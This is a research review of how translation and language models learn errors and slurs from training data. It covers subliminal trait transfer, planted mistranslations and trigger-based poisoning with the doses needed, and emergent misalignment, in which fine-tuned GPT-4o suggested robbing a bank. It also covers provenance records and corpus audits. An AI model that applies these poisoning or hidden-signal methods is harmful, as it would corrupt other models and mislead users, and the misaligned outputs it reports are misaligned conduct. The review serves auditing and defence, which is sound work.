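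The students of the adjusted teachers had 58.9% fewer oscillatory hallucinations than ordinary students and 23.7% less extractive memorization, with almost no change in translation quality. The memorization result is less reliable, because memorization fell in only four of the five directions and by very different amounts. Fine-tuning the teacher on random pairs instead cut memorization by 11.9% but increased oscillatory hallucinations by 9.8%, so the choice of pairs matters. Generating the teacher's translations by comparing several candidates for each sentence, instead of always taking the most likely next word, also reduced oscillatory hallucinations but required more computation. It brought them below the baseline's level but left natural hallucinations well above it.

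Adaptive-SeqKD selects pairs by the teacher's confidence, so it won't necessarily remove harmful correspondences. If the teacher reliably reproduces a slur, the method would classify that pair as high-quality data. The experiments also used older translation models, and distillation from a large general-purpose language model may behave differently.

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared toxicity more directly, using two versions of Meta's 200-language translation system. They used each version to translate about 473,000 English sentences that mention people's identities, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. The 3.3-billion-parameter version added toxicity to 0.36% of the translations and the distilled 600-million-parameter version to 0.38%. Most of the terms that most often led to added toxicity were the same in both versions, including "lesbian", "gay", "queer" and "barrel-chested".

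One difference was that the nonsense word "doff" often produced toxic translations in the large model but not in the small one, perhaps because the large model connected it with "dof", South African slang for "stupid". The researchers expected the models to be similar overall because the small one was trained to match the large one's output probabilities. But they had no undistilled model of the small one's size for comparison, so some of the shared toxicity may come from shared training data. The safest conclusion is that distillation did not remove the toxicity.

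### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A person who knows both languages could in principle find all of these errors by reading the pairs. Subliminal learning is harder to audit, because a student model picks up a trait from data that contains no reference to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect, and Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

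In the main experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning. The same procedure can transmit broadly misaligned behavior.

The preference for owls did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The finding is also limited because, according to a Nature Asia summary, the traits were simple and the mechanism was unclear.

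Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used data closer to ordinary instruction data. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions from Alpaca, a 2023 instruction dataset. After removing anything about counting or spelling, they trained a student on the answers. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they restricted the training of both models to the attention layers. A control student trained on the untrained model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6%, so the trained teacher's answers carried the skill despite the filtering.

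The same researchers trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which give more information than the text alone. This matters to an auditor because the student learned both the behavior and the condition that triggers it. WeChat's slur also depended on the rest of the sentence, although nothing suggests that it arose this way.

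### The dispute over the cause

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the transfer depends on this restriction. Before training, 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers named wolves. After the model was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights.

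How often the inherited trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time under the default system prompt, which it had seen in training, named them 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. An auditor who tests a model under a different prompt from the one used in fine-tuning could therefore miss an inherited trait.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute this transfer to steering vectors, which are directions that push a model's behavior towards some trait when added to its internal activations. The instruction to love cats acts roughly like such a vector. It slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and the easiest way for the student to match those numbers is to learn a similar vector, which also makes it favor cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the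 teacher while it wrote numbers, almost nothing transferred. This account also explains why the base model matters, since a vector's side effects on the numbers differ from model to model. In three models, transfer occurred with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, describe how the signal builds up during training. For a prompt p and a response r, they define a preference gap:

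G(p, r) = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

A hypothetical sequence of numbers with a log probability of −20.0 under the instruction to love owls and −20.3 under neutral instructions has a gap of 0.3. Single gaps can be negative, but for text that the biased teacher wrote, their average can't be negative. The gap of a single training example only weakly predicts where the student will move, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27, but the small effects add up over 200 steps. When the researchers sorted the examples into groups by gap, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

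They also built a defense that penalizes the student during training if it moves too far along the direction of the trait. In one experiment, it cut the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But a developer has to know which trait to guard against, because the method calculates the direction from an instruction that expresses the trait.

These accounts agree on a good deal. A learned direction can be the mechanism while LoRA makes that direction easy to learn, and Liu and colleagues used LoRA for all their students. The accounts disagree on three points.

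In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, using students of cat-loving teachers to interpret prompts for an image generator. On the prompt "My favorite animal.", students with all their language-model weights trained raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students. This contradicts the claim that subliminal learning vanishes without LoRA, but it rests on two fully fine-tuned students and one prompt. The model was also newer, and the training sets had 100,000 sequences instead of the 10,000 that Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues used. The extra data may explain why the results differ, since in another test by Amjith and colleagues, which used LoRA, ten times as much data made the shift towards the trait more than six times as large.

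The second is about Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in it, but Blank and colleagues did. The third is whether a steering vector fully explains what the student learns. The best single vector Dubiński and colleagues found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, compared with the student's 59.8%. It failed entirely on counts outside its training range, where the student got 11.1% right. Blank and colleagues also say that their vector doesn't explain everything.

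The present evidence doesn't seem strong enough to call the effect an "artifact". Even if it did need LoRA, it would still be a practical concern because many developers use LoRA. But the effect is fragile, and none of these experiments tested whether a slur or a stereotype about a group can pass from model to model this way. The transferred trait may not even be an attitude. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more than the original model (8%). However, students of teachers that hated owls or the color crimson rarely named them as favorites.

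Searching the pairs for identity terms can't find a trait that the pairs never mention. Recording which model wrote the pairs helps, because a developer can then avoid a teacher that shares the student's base model. Any student can still copy errors that are visible in the text, whatever its base model.

Auditors can also examine the student model directly. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in a student's weights with the directions of 12,688 English words, without using the training data. The teacher's favorite animal or color ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. The method worked less well for dislikes. For 19 students whose teachers hated something, a version of the search ranked "disgusting" first every time. It found what the teacher hated in only ten cases, and only after the researchers had removed the top words one by one.

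## How much bad data it takes to teach a wrong mapping

The errors described so far do harm only if a model learns them. The number of wrong pairs needed to teach an error depends less on the size of the corpus than on how many correct pairs contain the same term.

### The share among pairs that contain the term

The tendency of a model's probabilities to match the frequencies in its data follows from the usual training method, maximum likelihood. Take one input, and let q(y) be the share of its pairs that have output y and p(y) the probability that the model gives to y. Training reduces the average loss:

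loss = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over all outputs and is smallest when p(y) equals q(y) for each of them. In an invented example, 75% of the pairs for a term have a slur as the output and 25% have the correct word. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives the slur a probability of 75%. It rises to 0.69 if the model gives the slur 50%, and to 0.65 if it gives it 90%. The formula doesn't depend on whether an output is true or insulting, or on the millions of pairs in which the term doesn't occur.

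Now suppose that a corpus of 10 million pairs contains the names of two groups, and that each name is paired with the same slur 60 times. (These numbers are invented too.) The rarer name occurs in 80 pairs, so the slur appears in 75% of them. The common name occurs in 20,000 pairs, so the slur appears in 0.3%. Each error makes up 0.0006% of the whole corpus. For the slur to appear in 75% of the common name's pairs as well, the corpus would need nearly 60,000 wrong pairs, assuming the name's other 19,940 pairs stayed in.

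A repeated error can become the most likely output even when it appears in much less than half of the pairs. Most sentences have many correct translations, which share the probability, while the error always has the same wording. If 70 correct pairs are spread evenly over five wordings, each wording has 14 pairs, so an error repeated in 30 pairs is the most likely single output. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) suggests that this happens with training pairs whose "translation" is just a copy of the source. The copy may be more probable than any single good translation.

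Beam search, the traditional way to generate translations, exaggerates the effect of bad training pairs. It builds a sentence word by word and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings. Müller and Sennrich (2021) found in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* that when about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search returned copies about 50% of the time. Drawing a sample of outputs and choosing the one most similar to the rest reduced this to below 10%.

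In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether small models discount falsehoods because they contradict the rest of the training data. Each mathematics problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability shared between it and every wrong solution the error generator could have written. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the correct solution got 48.8%, about what would be expected from the frequencies alone. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

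When 60% of the examples followed the false rule, the models gave its answer the higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they did so in 90%. The result was similar with Wikipedia text. Models trained on a mixture of true paragraphs and paragraphs that replaced every "France" with "Japan" did not assign higher probability to the true ones. One false rule of a different design did lose some probability, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The models were small and the errors artificial, but the results give little reason to expect a model to avoid learning a consistent mistake.

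### Scattered noise and copied text

The standard experiment on types of noise is now mostly of historical interest. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on a clean corpus and added noise equal to between 5% and 100% of its size. (At 100%, half of the training data is noise.) They made misaligned pairs by shuffling the sentences on one side, and untranslated pairs by copying one side onto the other. The clean system scored 27.2 BLEU, and the noise changed that score as follows:

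| Added noise | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sentences | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Scrambled word order, source side | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Scrambled word order, target side | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| French instead of German, source side | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| French instead of English, target side | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| English on both sides | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
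| German on both sides | −9.6 | −21.6 | −24.0 | −24.0 |
| Segments of at most 2 words | −0.1 | −0.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Segments of at most 5 words | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 | not tested |
| Raw web crawl (ParaCrawl) | +0.2 | −2.5 | −6.3 | −9.9 |

Adding 5% of pairs in which the German source was copied as the translation did five times as much damage as adding 100% of misaligned pairs. The misaligned pairs are random noise, but the copied pairs all teach the same rule, "repeat the input", which the system can apply to any German sentence. With 20% copied pairs, 60% of the system's outputs were exact copies of the source.

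Two other rows support the idea that the share of bad pairs among similar inputs is what matters. Pairs with English on both sides also teach copying, but they did almost no harm because the test sentences were German. In the 100% experiment with French targets, half of the target text was French, yet only 6.7% of the outputs were. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to subject matter, since the French pairs came from a different kind of text than the test sentences.

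The raw crawl contains all these problems. In a sample of 200 of its pairs, only 4% were exact copies, and another 10% had different German text on each side. The copies may still have caused much of the 9.9-point loss, given the damage caused by 5% of pure copies, but the pairs with different German text may also have contributed.

These systems used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers that replaced them, so the exact scores don't apply to current translators. The copying problem isn't limited to that design, since Müller and Sennrich saw it in transformers. For scattered noise in language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a share ε of the training text with random corruption and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

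increase ≈ C · ε^a

The values of C and a change with the model's size and its progress in training. Quality declines gradually as noise increases, and there is no threshold below which noise does no harm. But, as with the repeated pairs that Raunak and colleagues added, an average over ordinary text can't show whether the model has learned a wrong translation for a single name.

### Planted translations of chosen words

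Researchers have planted wrong translations in training data to measure how much bad data it takes to teach a wrong mapping for particular words. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used about 197,000 German–English pairs from recorded talks. In one experiment they planted "stop refugees" as the translation of the German for "help refugees", and in another they planted "illegal immigrants" as the translation of the German for "immigrants".

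When the corpus had no correct pairs for the phrase, 16 planted pairs (0.008% of the total) could be enough to produce the wrong translation in over 60% of test sentences. With 32 planted pairs the rate was at least 65%, and with thousands it approached 100%. In systems trained on tens of millions of pairs, planted shares as low as 0.006% still gave rates above 50%.

Correct pairs made the error harder to teach. Including 16 correct pairs for "immigrants" in the corpus roughly doubled the number of planted pairs needed to reach an error rate of 80%. The error almost vanished when correct pairs greatly outnumbered planted ones, and almost always appeared in the opposite case. This follows from the frequency argument, but the number of pairs mattered as well as the ratio. When there were equal numbers of correct and planted pairs, the error became more common as both numbers rose from 16 to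 128 and then to 1,024. Perhaps a term has to appear a certain number of times in training before a model reliably reproduces a planted phrase.

The timing of the correct pairs also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained systems on planted pairs for "immigrants" and then fine-tuned them on clean data that included correct pairs for the word. The wrong translation appeared at most 3% of the time, averaged over all the planted doses.

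In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) planted only English sentences and used a translation system to produce the German side, as in back-translation. Each sentence attached an unsuitable word to a chosen name or noun, such as "dopey" to "Albert Einstein". They added 1,024 such sentences to about 200,000 genuine pairs and 200,000 further English sentences.

| Chosen word | Occurrences in the clean data | Translations that contained the planted word |
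|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 14 | 91.8% |
| Albert Einstein | 21 | 68.8% |
| cigarette | 77 | 55.6% |
| earth | 342 | 2.6% |

Planted errors worked more often for rarer words. The comparison is imperfect because "flat", the word planted beside "earth", is itself common in the corpus. With 64 planted sentences instead of 1,024, the success rate was below 10% in all four cases. In a corpus 25 times as large, where "Einstein" had over 700 clean occurrences, 1,024 planted sentences worked 0.7% of the time.

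The amounts of bad data in the two studies aren't comparable. When a system generates the other half of each pair, some of its translations are accurate, so 1,024 planted sentences yield fewer than 1,024 wrong pairs. That may be why the mapping for "earth" was hard to corrupt even though the planted sentences outnumbered the clean ones three to one.

Outside translation, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents could teach language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The frequency argument probably explains this. If clean text almost never contains the trigger, adding more of it barely changes how often gibberish follows the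 trigger in the training data.

### Incorrect answers in instruction data

Training on instruction pairs with wrong answers on one subject can also change a model's behavior on others, an effect called emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each set covering a single field. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

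The researchers varied the share of incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. They gave each model 44 prompts and counted the responses that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Mild misbehavior appeared when 25% of the training answers gave subtly wrong health advice, whereas insecure computer code had to make up 75%.

The model's internal activity changed at a smaller share of wrong answers than its behavior did. One pattern, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the test of behavior still found nothing. The researchers warn that 25% is not a lower limit, because researchers had changed models in earlier work with much smaller shares of planted data. The change was easy to reverse in this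 case, since further training on 120 examples of secure code suppressed nearly all the misbehavior that insecure code had caused.

The frequency argument explains why a model trained on bad health advice gives bad health advice, but it doesn't explain the bank robbery. No particular wrong answer has to recur in these datasets, but a careless or malicious adviser might have written any of them, and OpenAI's researchers think that training strengthens that persona as a whole. Mistakes that have nothing like this in common seem to do less damage. *Shape of Thought* (2025) mixed correct worked solutions to mathematics problems with completely flawed ones, which made up between 25% and 100% of the data. Accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share rose, though moderate shares caused little loss. An auditor who searches for repeated phrases could therefore miss thousands of differently worded answers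 that all express contempt for the same group.

The 25% and 75% figures come from one model and two datasets. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures and put the turning point near 50%. In their charts, moral behavior got noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and for code it didn't get worse at all. They contradict themselves about smaller amounts, reporting in the abstract that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically reduces performance in the field but calling the effect insignificant in the results section.

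Other models may not show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate also depends on which model judges the answers and on the scoring thresholds.

### From planted errors to accidental ones

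The training objective works the same way whether an attacker or a mining program made the pair, but the pairs themselves differ. Planted pairs repeat one exact mistranslation in otherwise accurate sentences, often for a term that has few or no correct pairs. Accidental mismatches vary more in wording, often contain other errors, and usually compete with correct pairs. Each accidental mismatch should therefore have less effect than a planted pair, and 16 of them probably won't have the effect that 16 planted ones did.

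Accidental errors can make up for this in number, since one website template or translation plug-in may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A distilled student model may also absorb more of them, since the student models in Dankers and Raunak's study memorized more than ordinary models of the same size. Names of small groups in languages with little text are probably the most exposed, because a few dozen bad pairs could outnumber the good ones.

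There is less direct evidence from natural data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that language models reproduce factual errors from their training text, and that later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data instead of synthetic bad advice, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned.

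In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited real training documents and retrained models on them to see how the models' factual knowledge and gender bias changed. They selected the documents using word co-occurrence counts and search methods, but these documents did not fully explain what the models knew or how they were biased. An auditor can therefore use a count of wrong pairs to decide which terms to test first, but a low count is not enough to clear a term.

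## Recording where each pair came from

Suppose an auditor finds 60 sentence pairs that match the name of a group with the same slur. If most of them come from one website's template, the developer can remove that site's pairs and check similar sites. If they come from dozens of unrelated sites, the cause is more likely the matching software or a translation system that all those sites used. The auditor can rarely tell which from the sentences alone, so they need each pair's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was processed.

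### Fields to keep for every pair

Each field below helps to trace a particular kind of fault. The last three apply only to synthetic pairs.

| Field | A fault that an auditor can't diagnose without it |
|---|---|
| Web address of each side | One site's template repeats a bad word choice on thousands of pages |
| Crawl date of each side | The page dates from a period when a popular translation plug-in had a known fault |
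| Direction of translation | A translator softened an insult, and training in the reverse direction teaches the model to add one |
| Language label and its confidence, for each side | A neighboring language's ordinary name for a group is an insult in this one |
| Alignment method and score | A one-way search matched one stock sentence with many unrelated ones |
| Filters applied | A blocklist removed English pages with a slur and left only milder English to match |
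| Number of copies before deduplication | The same wrong pair stood on 5,000 pages |
| Generating model and exact version | Only one release of the model makes the mistake |
| Prompt and sampling settings | The prompt asked for "inspiring" biographies, and the model began them with "despite" |
| Seed item | One badly worded example shaped thousands of others |

The crawl date is more useful if the record also points to the archived page. Some translation plug-ins leave recognisable traces in a page's HTML, but plain-text versions of a crawl don't contain them. AllenAI's *Dataset Card for No Language Left Behind*, which documents a public rebuild of the pairs that Meta mined for its 200-language system, gives this as one reason the rebuild still contains machine translations. With that pointer, an auditor can at least check the HTML behind a few dozen suspicious pairs.

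The choice of alignment method can change a corpus a great deal. For Maltese, *Paracrawl Benchmarks* offers 2,686,133 deduplicated pairs from the aligner Vecalign but only 393,783 from a version of Bleualign, another aligner. If a developer merges such files without labels, nobody can later tell which aligner produced a particular pair.

Some corpora never recorded which side of a pair was the original. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) describes a large collection whose developers had to pick a source language for such data without knowing the real translation direction. They keep the language codes from the original corpora beside their own, which helps if a code was converted incorrectly.

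Deduplication can hide how often a mistake occurred. OPUS, a large public collection of parallel corpora, offers one file format that contains only unique pairs. An auditor who searches this file to explain a model trained on the full data will undercount the errors that repeated most. This problem doesn't arise if the developer trained on the same file.

### Descriptions of a whole dataset

To find the source of a repeated error, an auditor can compare the wrong pairs with all pairs that contain the same term. For any value v of a field, such as a particular website:

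ratio(v) = share of wrong pairs with v / share of all the term's pairs with v

In an invented example, a group's name occurs in 400 pairs, 60 of them wrong. One website supplied 50 of the 400 pairs (12.5%) and 45 of the 60 wrong ones (75%), so its share of the wrong pairs is 6 times its share of all the pairs. One version of the alignment software produced 80% of all the pairs and 80% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1. The website is the obvious place to start. A description that applies to every pair in the corpus always gives a ratio of 1, so it is no help in finding where the errors came from.

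Datasheets and data cards describe a dataset as a whole, including what it contains, how its developers collected it, what it is for and what its limitations are. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research effort that audits widely used datasets, also works mainly at the level of whole datasets. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, credit it with documenting how often license and attribution information is missing or ambiguous. Its Data Provenance Explorer lets developers look up and filter datasets by such properties. This can help them avoid a dataset of unclear origin, but it won't identify a bad pair inside a well-documented one.

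AllenAI's card for the rebuilt Meta data warns that some of the translations are machine-made and that nobody has specifically studied the data's biases. The OPUS entry for the same data lists the filters once for the entire corpus: language identification, a filter based on emoji and, for some high-resource languages, a language model. An auditor can't tell from this list whether the language model checked a particular pair.

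### What existing corpora keep for each pair

Meta published metadata and a script for recreating its mined pairs instead of the text itself. *No Language Left Behind* reports that its researchers tracked the web address of every sentence so that people could look up a website's license terms. Auditors can also use these addresses to find errors. In the rebuilt version, every pair has an alignment score, and each side has a language identification score, a source and a field for the address.

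The address field can be empty, however. AllenAI gives web addresses only for sentences from Common Crawl, not for those from other collections. The card's sample record pairs a sentence in Acehnese with one in Balinese, two languages of Indonesia. The Acehnese sentence came from text released by ParaCrawl and has no address. The Balinese one came from a Common Crawl file dated 19 February 2020, but its address field contains only a line break. An auditor could still find the Balinese page by searching that file.

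Other corpora record different details about each pair. El-Kishky and colleagues give the web domain and both URLs for each pair of documents in CCAligned. ParaCrawl's raw files give both URLs for each pair of sentences and sometimes a score from the aligner. For the European Parliament's proceedings, OPUS lists the two documents and the numbers of the matching sentences. That is enough to find the original context, but it doesn't show why the software matched the sentences.

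A lost record can be only partly reconstructed. Wicks, Post and Koehn (2024), in *Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext*, found that eight of the ten largest corpora on OPUS consisted of separate sentences without their documents. Global mining makes it impossible to rebuild those documents from the released pairs. ParaCrawl was more promising because its software had matched documents first. The researchers searched the original text for exact copies of each sentence and recorded its position, its language identification score and how often it was repeated in the corpus. They left out about a third of ParaCrawl because retrieving its original text from Common Crawl's servers was too slow and unreliable. They point out that miners could avoid this work by keeping the document information from the start.

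*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project that recorded where its pairs came from. The project mined about 1.1 billion sentence pairs linking English with 28 other languages and preserved document structure from the start of the extraction. In the project's document-level data, each match lists the sentence positions on both sides and separate scores from the aligner and the cleaning software. The researchers also machine-translated English web text into 36 languages and language variants, and published the results as a separate collection of synthetic corpora. A developer can therefore leave out these translations without having to detect them, although undetected machine translations may remain among the mined pairs.

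HPLT also needs a field that most lists omit, showing whether a pair was matched through English. Its developers used the English documents as a bridge between the other languages, which produced parallel documents for 406 language pairs. One wrong match between an English and a Danish document could give the Danish document wrong partners in up to 27 more languages. An auditor who doesn't know that these pairs came through English might mistake them for independent errors.

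### Records of generation and training

Synthetic pairs need a record of both the source text and how a model made the pairs from it. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, warn that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources. Even if a developer keeps every prompt and answer, the generating model's training data may be secret.

Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, propose that the record for each synthetic item include at least the seed, the generating model, the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the code version, and the item's status before and after filtering. A fixed list, or manifest, then identifies which items went into each training run. The record can also list several sources for one item, which would matter for Self-Instruct, where each new instruction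 had eight possible parents.

They argue that developers should record which seed produced each item when they generate the data. Two different seeds can produce an identical item, and no later analysis of the item can establish which one did. Adding a plausible label afterwards would only hide the fact that the source is unknown.

Chang and Zhu tested the idea on their own collection of synthetic Japanese speech about handing over patient care. All 113 items under review had linked audio, transcripts, notes and checklists of facts, yet the researchers couldn't trace exactly where the items came from. They had recorded the generating models under names that can point to different versions over time. They hadn't recorded the versions of the speech software and code used for the clips, and one prompt used for checking had no version. The collection was small and private and contained no translation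 pairs, but the mistake is easy to repeat. If a developer records only a model's general name, an auditor can't connect a slur to the update that introduced it.

Even a good record may not match the data the developer trained on. Akgül and colleagues' method, Verifiable Fine-Tuning, is meant to prove that they match. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a manifest that covers the data sources, preprocessing and licenses. Software then produces a mathematical proof that the released model resulted from the declared data and training procedure, without revealing the data.

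Generating the proof for one LoRA training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days if the software handled them one at a time. Checking the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a developer had retrained on the filtered corpus instead of the old one. But the method covers only fine-tuning that changes a limited set of weights, and a proof would be valid even if the corpus were full of slurs.

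### How an old mining error could reach Omnilingual MT

Meta's 2026 translation system shows how much of this history can remain out of reach. Alastruey and colleagues list these sources for the translation part of its main training data:

| Source | Approximate sentences or entries | Approximate languages |
|---|---|---|
| Panlex, a collection of dictionaries | 2 billion | 1,000 |
| Bible translations | 600 million | 1,600 |
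| Mixture that roughly reproduces the 2022 training data | 500 million | 200 |
| Back-translated data | 135 million | over 2,000 |
| Group of other highly multilingual datasets | 55 million | 500 |
| Tatoeba, example sentences from volunteers | 25 million | 500 |
| Datasets for single languages or small groups of languages | 8 million | 100 |
| Newly mined pairs | 100,000 | 60 |

These sizes don't show how often the model trained on each source. Alastruey and colleagues say they sampled the sources according to weights in this list, but the list contains none. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the size of the back-translated data as both 230 million and 270 million sentences. They acknowledge that they don't describe the data in enough detail for others to replicate the training.

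If the 2022 data paired an English sentence containing a minority's neutral name with a sentence containing a slur in another language, that pair could remain in the reproduced mixture. Nobody has reported such a case in this system. The only new filter the paper describes for this mixture removes low-quality pages by their web addresses. Meta's newer encoder, OmniSONAR, is much better at detecting small differences in meaning, but the paper doesn't mention using it to rescore the old pairs. The newly mined pairs depended on it, but there is only one of them for every 5,000 sentences in the old mixture.

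The error could also come through the earlier translation system. Alastruey and colleagues used Meta's 2022 model, without further training, to write some of the new synthetic translations. If that model had learned the slur from the mined pairs, it could have reproduced the slur when translating text unrelated to the original websites.

The harm from a mistranslation would depend on which side of the pair was written by a machine. Part of the synthetic data consists of educational English text that was machine-translated into other languages. If one of those translations contained a slur, the new model would learn to produce it, because the translation is the output. In ordinary back-translation, the machine-written sentence is the input, so the same mistake would teach the new model to translate a slur as a neutral name. The developers filtered the synthetic pairs by OmniSONAR similarity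 and by simpler signs of failure, such as repetition, but a fluent translation with one wrong word might still pass.

They also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that they had trained further, partly on web text and on Bible translations in more than 1,700 languages. It was their best version at the time. Without a label on each synthetic pair, an auditor couldn't tell which of the two systems had written a slur, or which version of Llama to test.

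Filtering by address works well when a site itself produces the bad pairs. Blocking one domain can remove thousands of pairs that came from a bad template or mass-produced translations, though it also removes the site's correct pairs. Filtering helps much less when the mining software wrongly matches harmless sentences from two respectable websites, because neither address is suspicious. It can also miss bad pairs from a reputable site that uses a faulty translation plug-in. If Meta's copy has the same blank addresses as the public rebuild, filtering by address won't work on those sentences at all.

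Blocking an address in 2026 also does not change what the 2022 model already learned from it. To remove an error that came through that model, the developer would have to identify the pairs it generated and either delete them or translate the text again with a corrected system.

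## Reading a sample of the corpus

Provenance records help an auditor trace a bad pair only after someone has found it. Auditors usually start by reading a random sample. Kreutzer and colleagues' 2021 audit set the pattern for this, and several later teams have copied it. A random sample works well for judging the overall quality of a corpus, but it is a poor way to find a slur that occurs in a hundred pairs out of a million, so the auditor has to choose pairs differently when looking for one.

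### What 100 lines per language revealed

Kreutzer and colleagues examined 205 corpora, each holding one language's share of a larger public dataset. Three of the datasets (CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix) contain sentence pairs, and two (OSCAR and mC4) contain text in single languages. The researchers usually drew 100 random lines from each corpus. They covered at least the ten smallest languages in each dataset, and others for which they could find speakers. The 51 volunteers were together proficient in about 70 languages, and each line had a single annotator.

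Volunteers labelled each pair as correct or as having one of three faults. "Wrong translation" meant that both sides were in the right language but differed in meaning, as when "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" was paired with a Kikongo sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France. "Wrong language" meant real text in another language, and "not language" covered content such as strings of symbols and product codes. Volunteers also flagged pornographic and offensive lines.

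The results for the sentence pairs depend heavily on how one averages them:

| | CCAligned | ParaCrawl | WikiMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all languages weighted equally | 29.3% | 76.1% | 23.7% |
| Correct, languages weighted by size | 53.5% | 83.0% | 50.6% |
| Wrong translation, weighted equally | 29.5% | 19.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong translation, weighted by size | 32.3% | 15.3% | 47.1% |
| Wrong language, weighted equally | 9.4% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
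| Wrong language, weighted by size | 3.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Not language, weighted equally | 31.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Not language, weighted by size | 10.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

When quality is averaged across languages by size, a large language can hide the failure of a small one. In WikiMatrix, Ukrainian has 2.6 million pairs with English, and 87% of its sample was correct. Low German has 179,000 pairs, and 2% of its sample was correct. The two average 44% when weighted equally and 81% when weighted by size. Reading a random sample of a whole dataset without separating the languages can hide failures in the same way. A line drawn from mC4 has more than a 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, all of which are nearly perfect.

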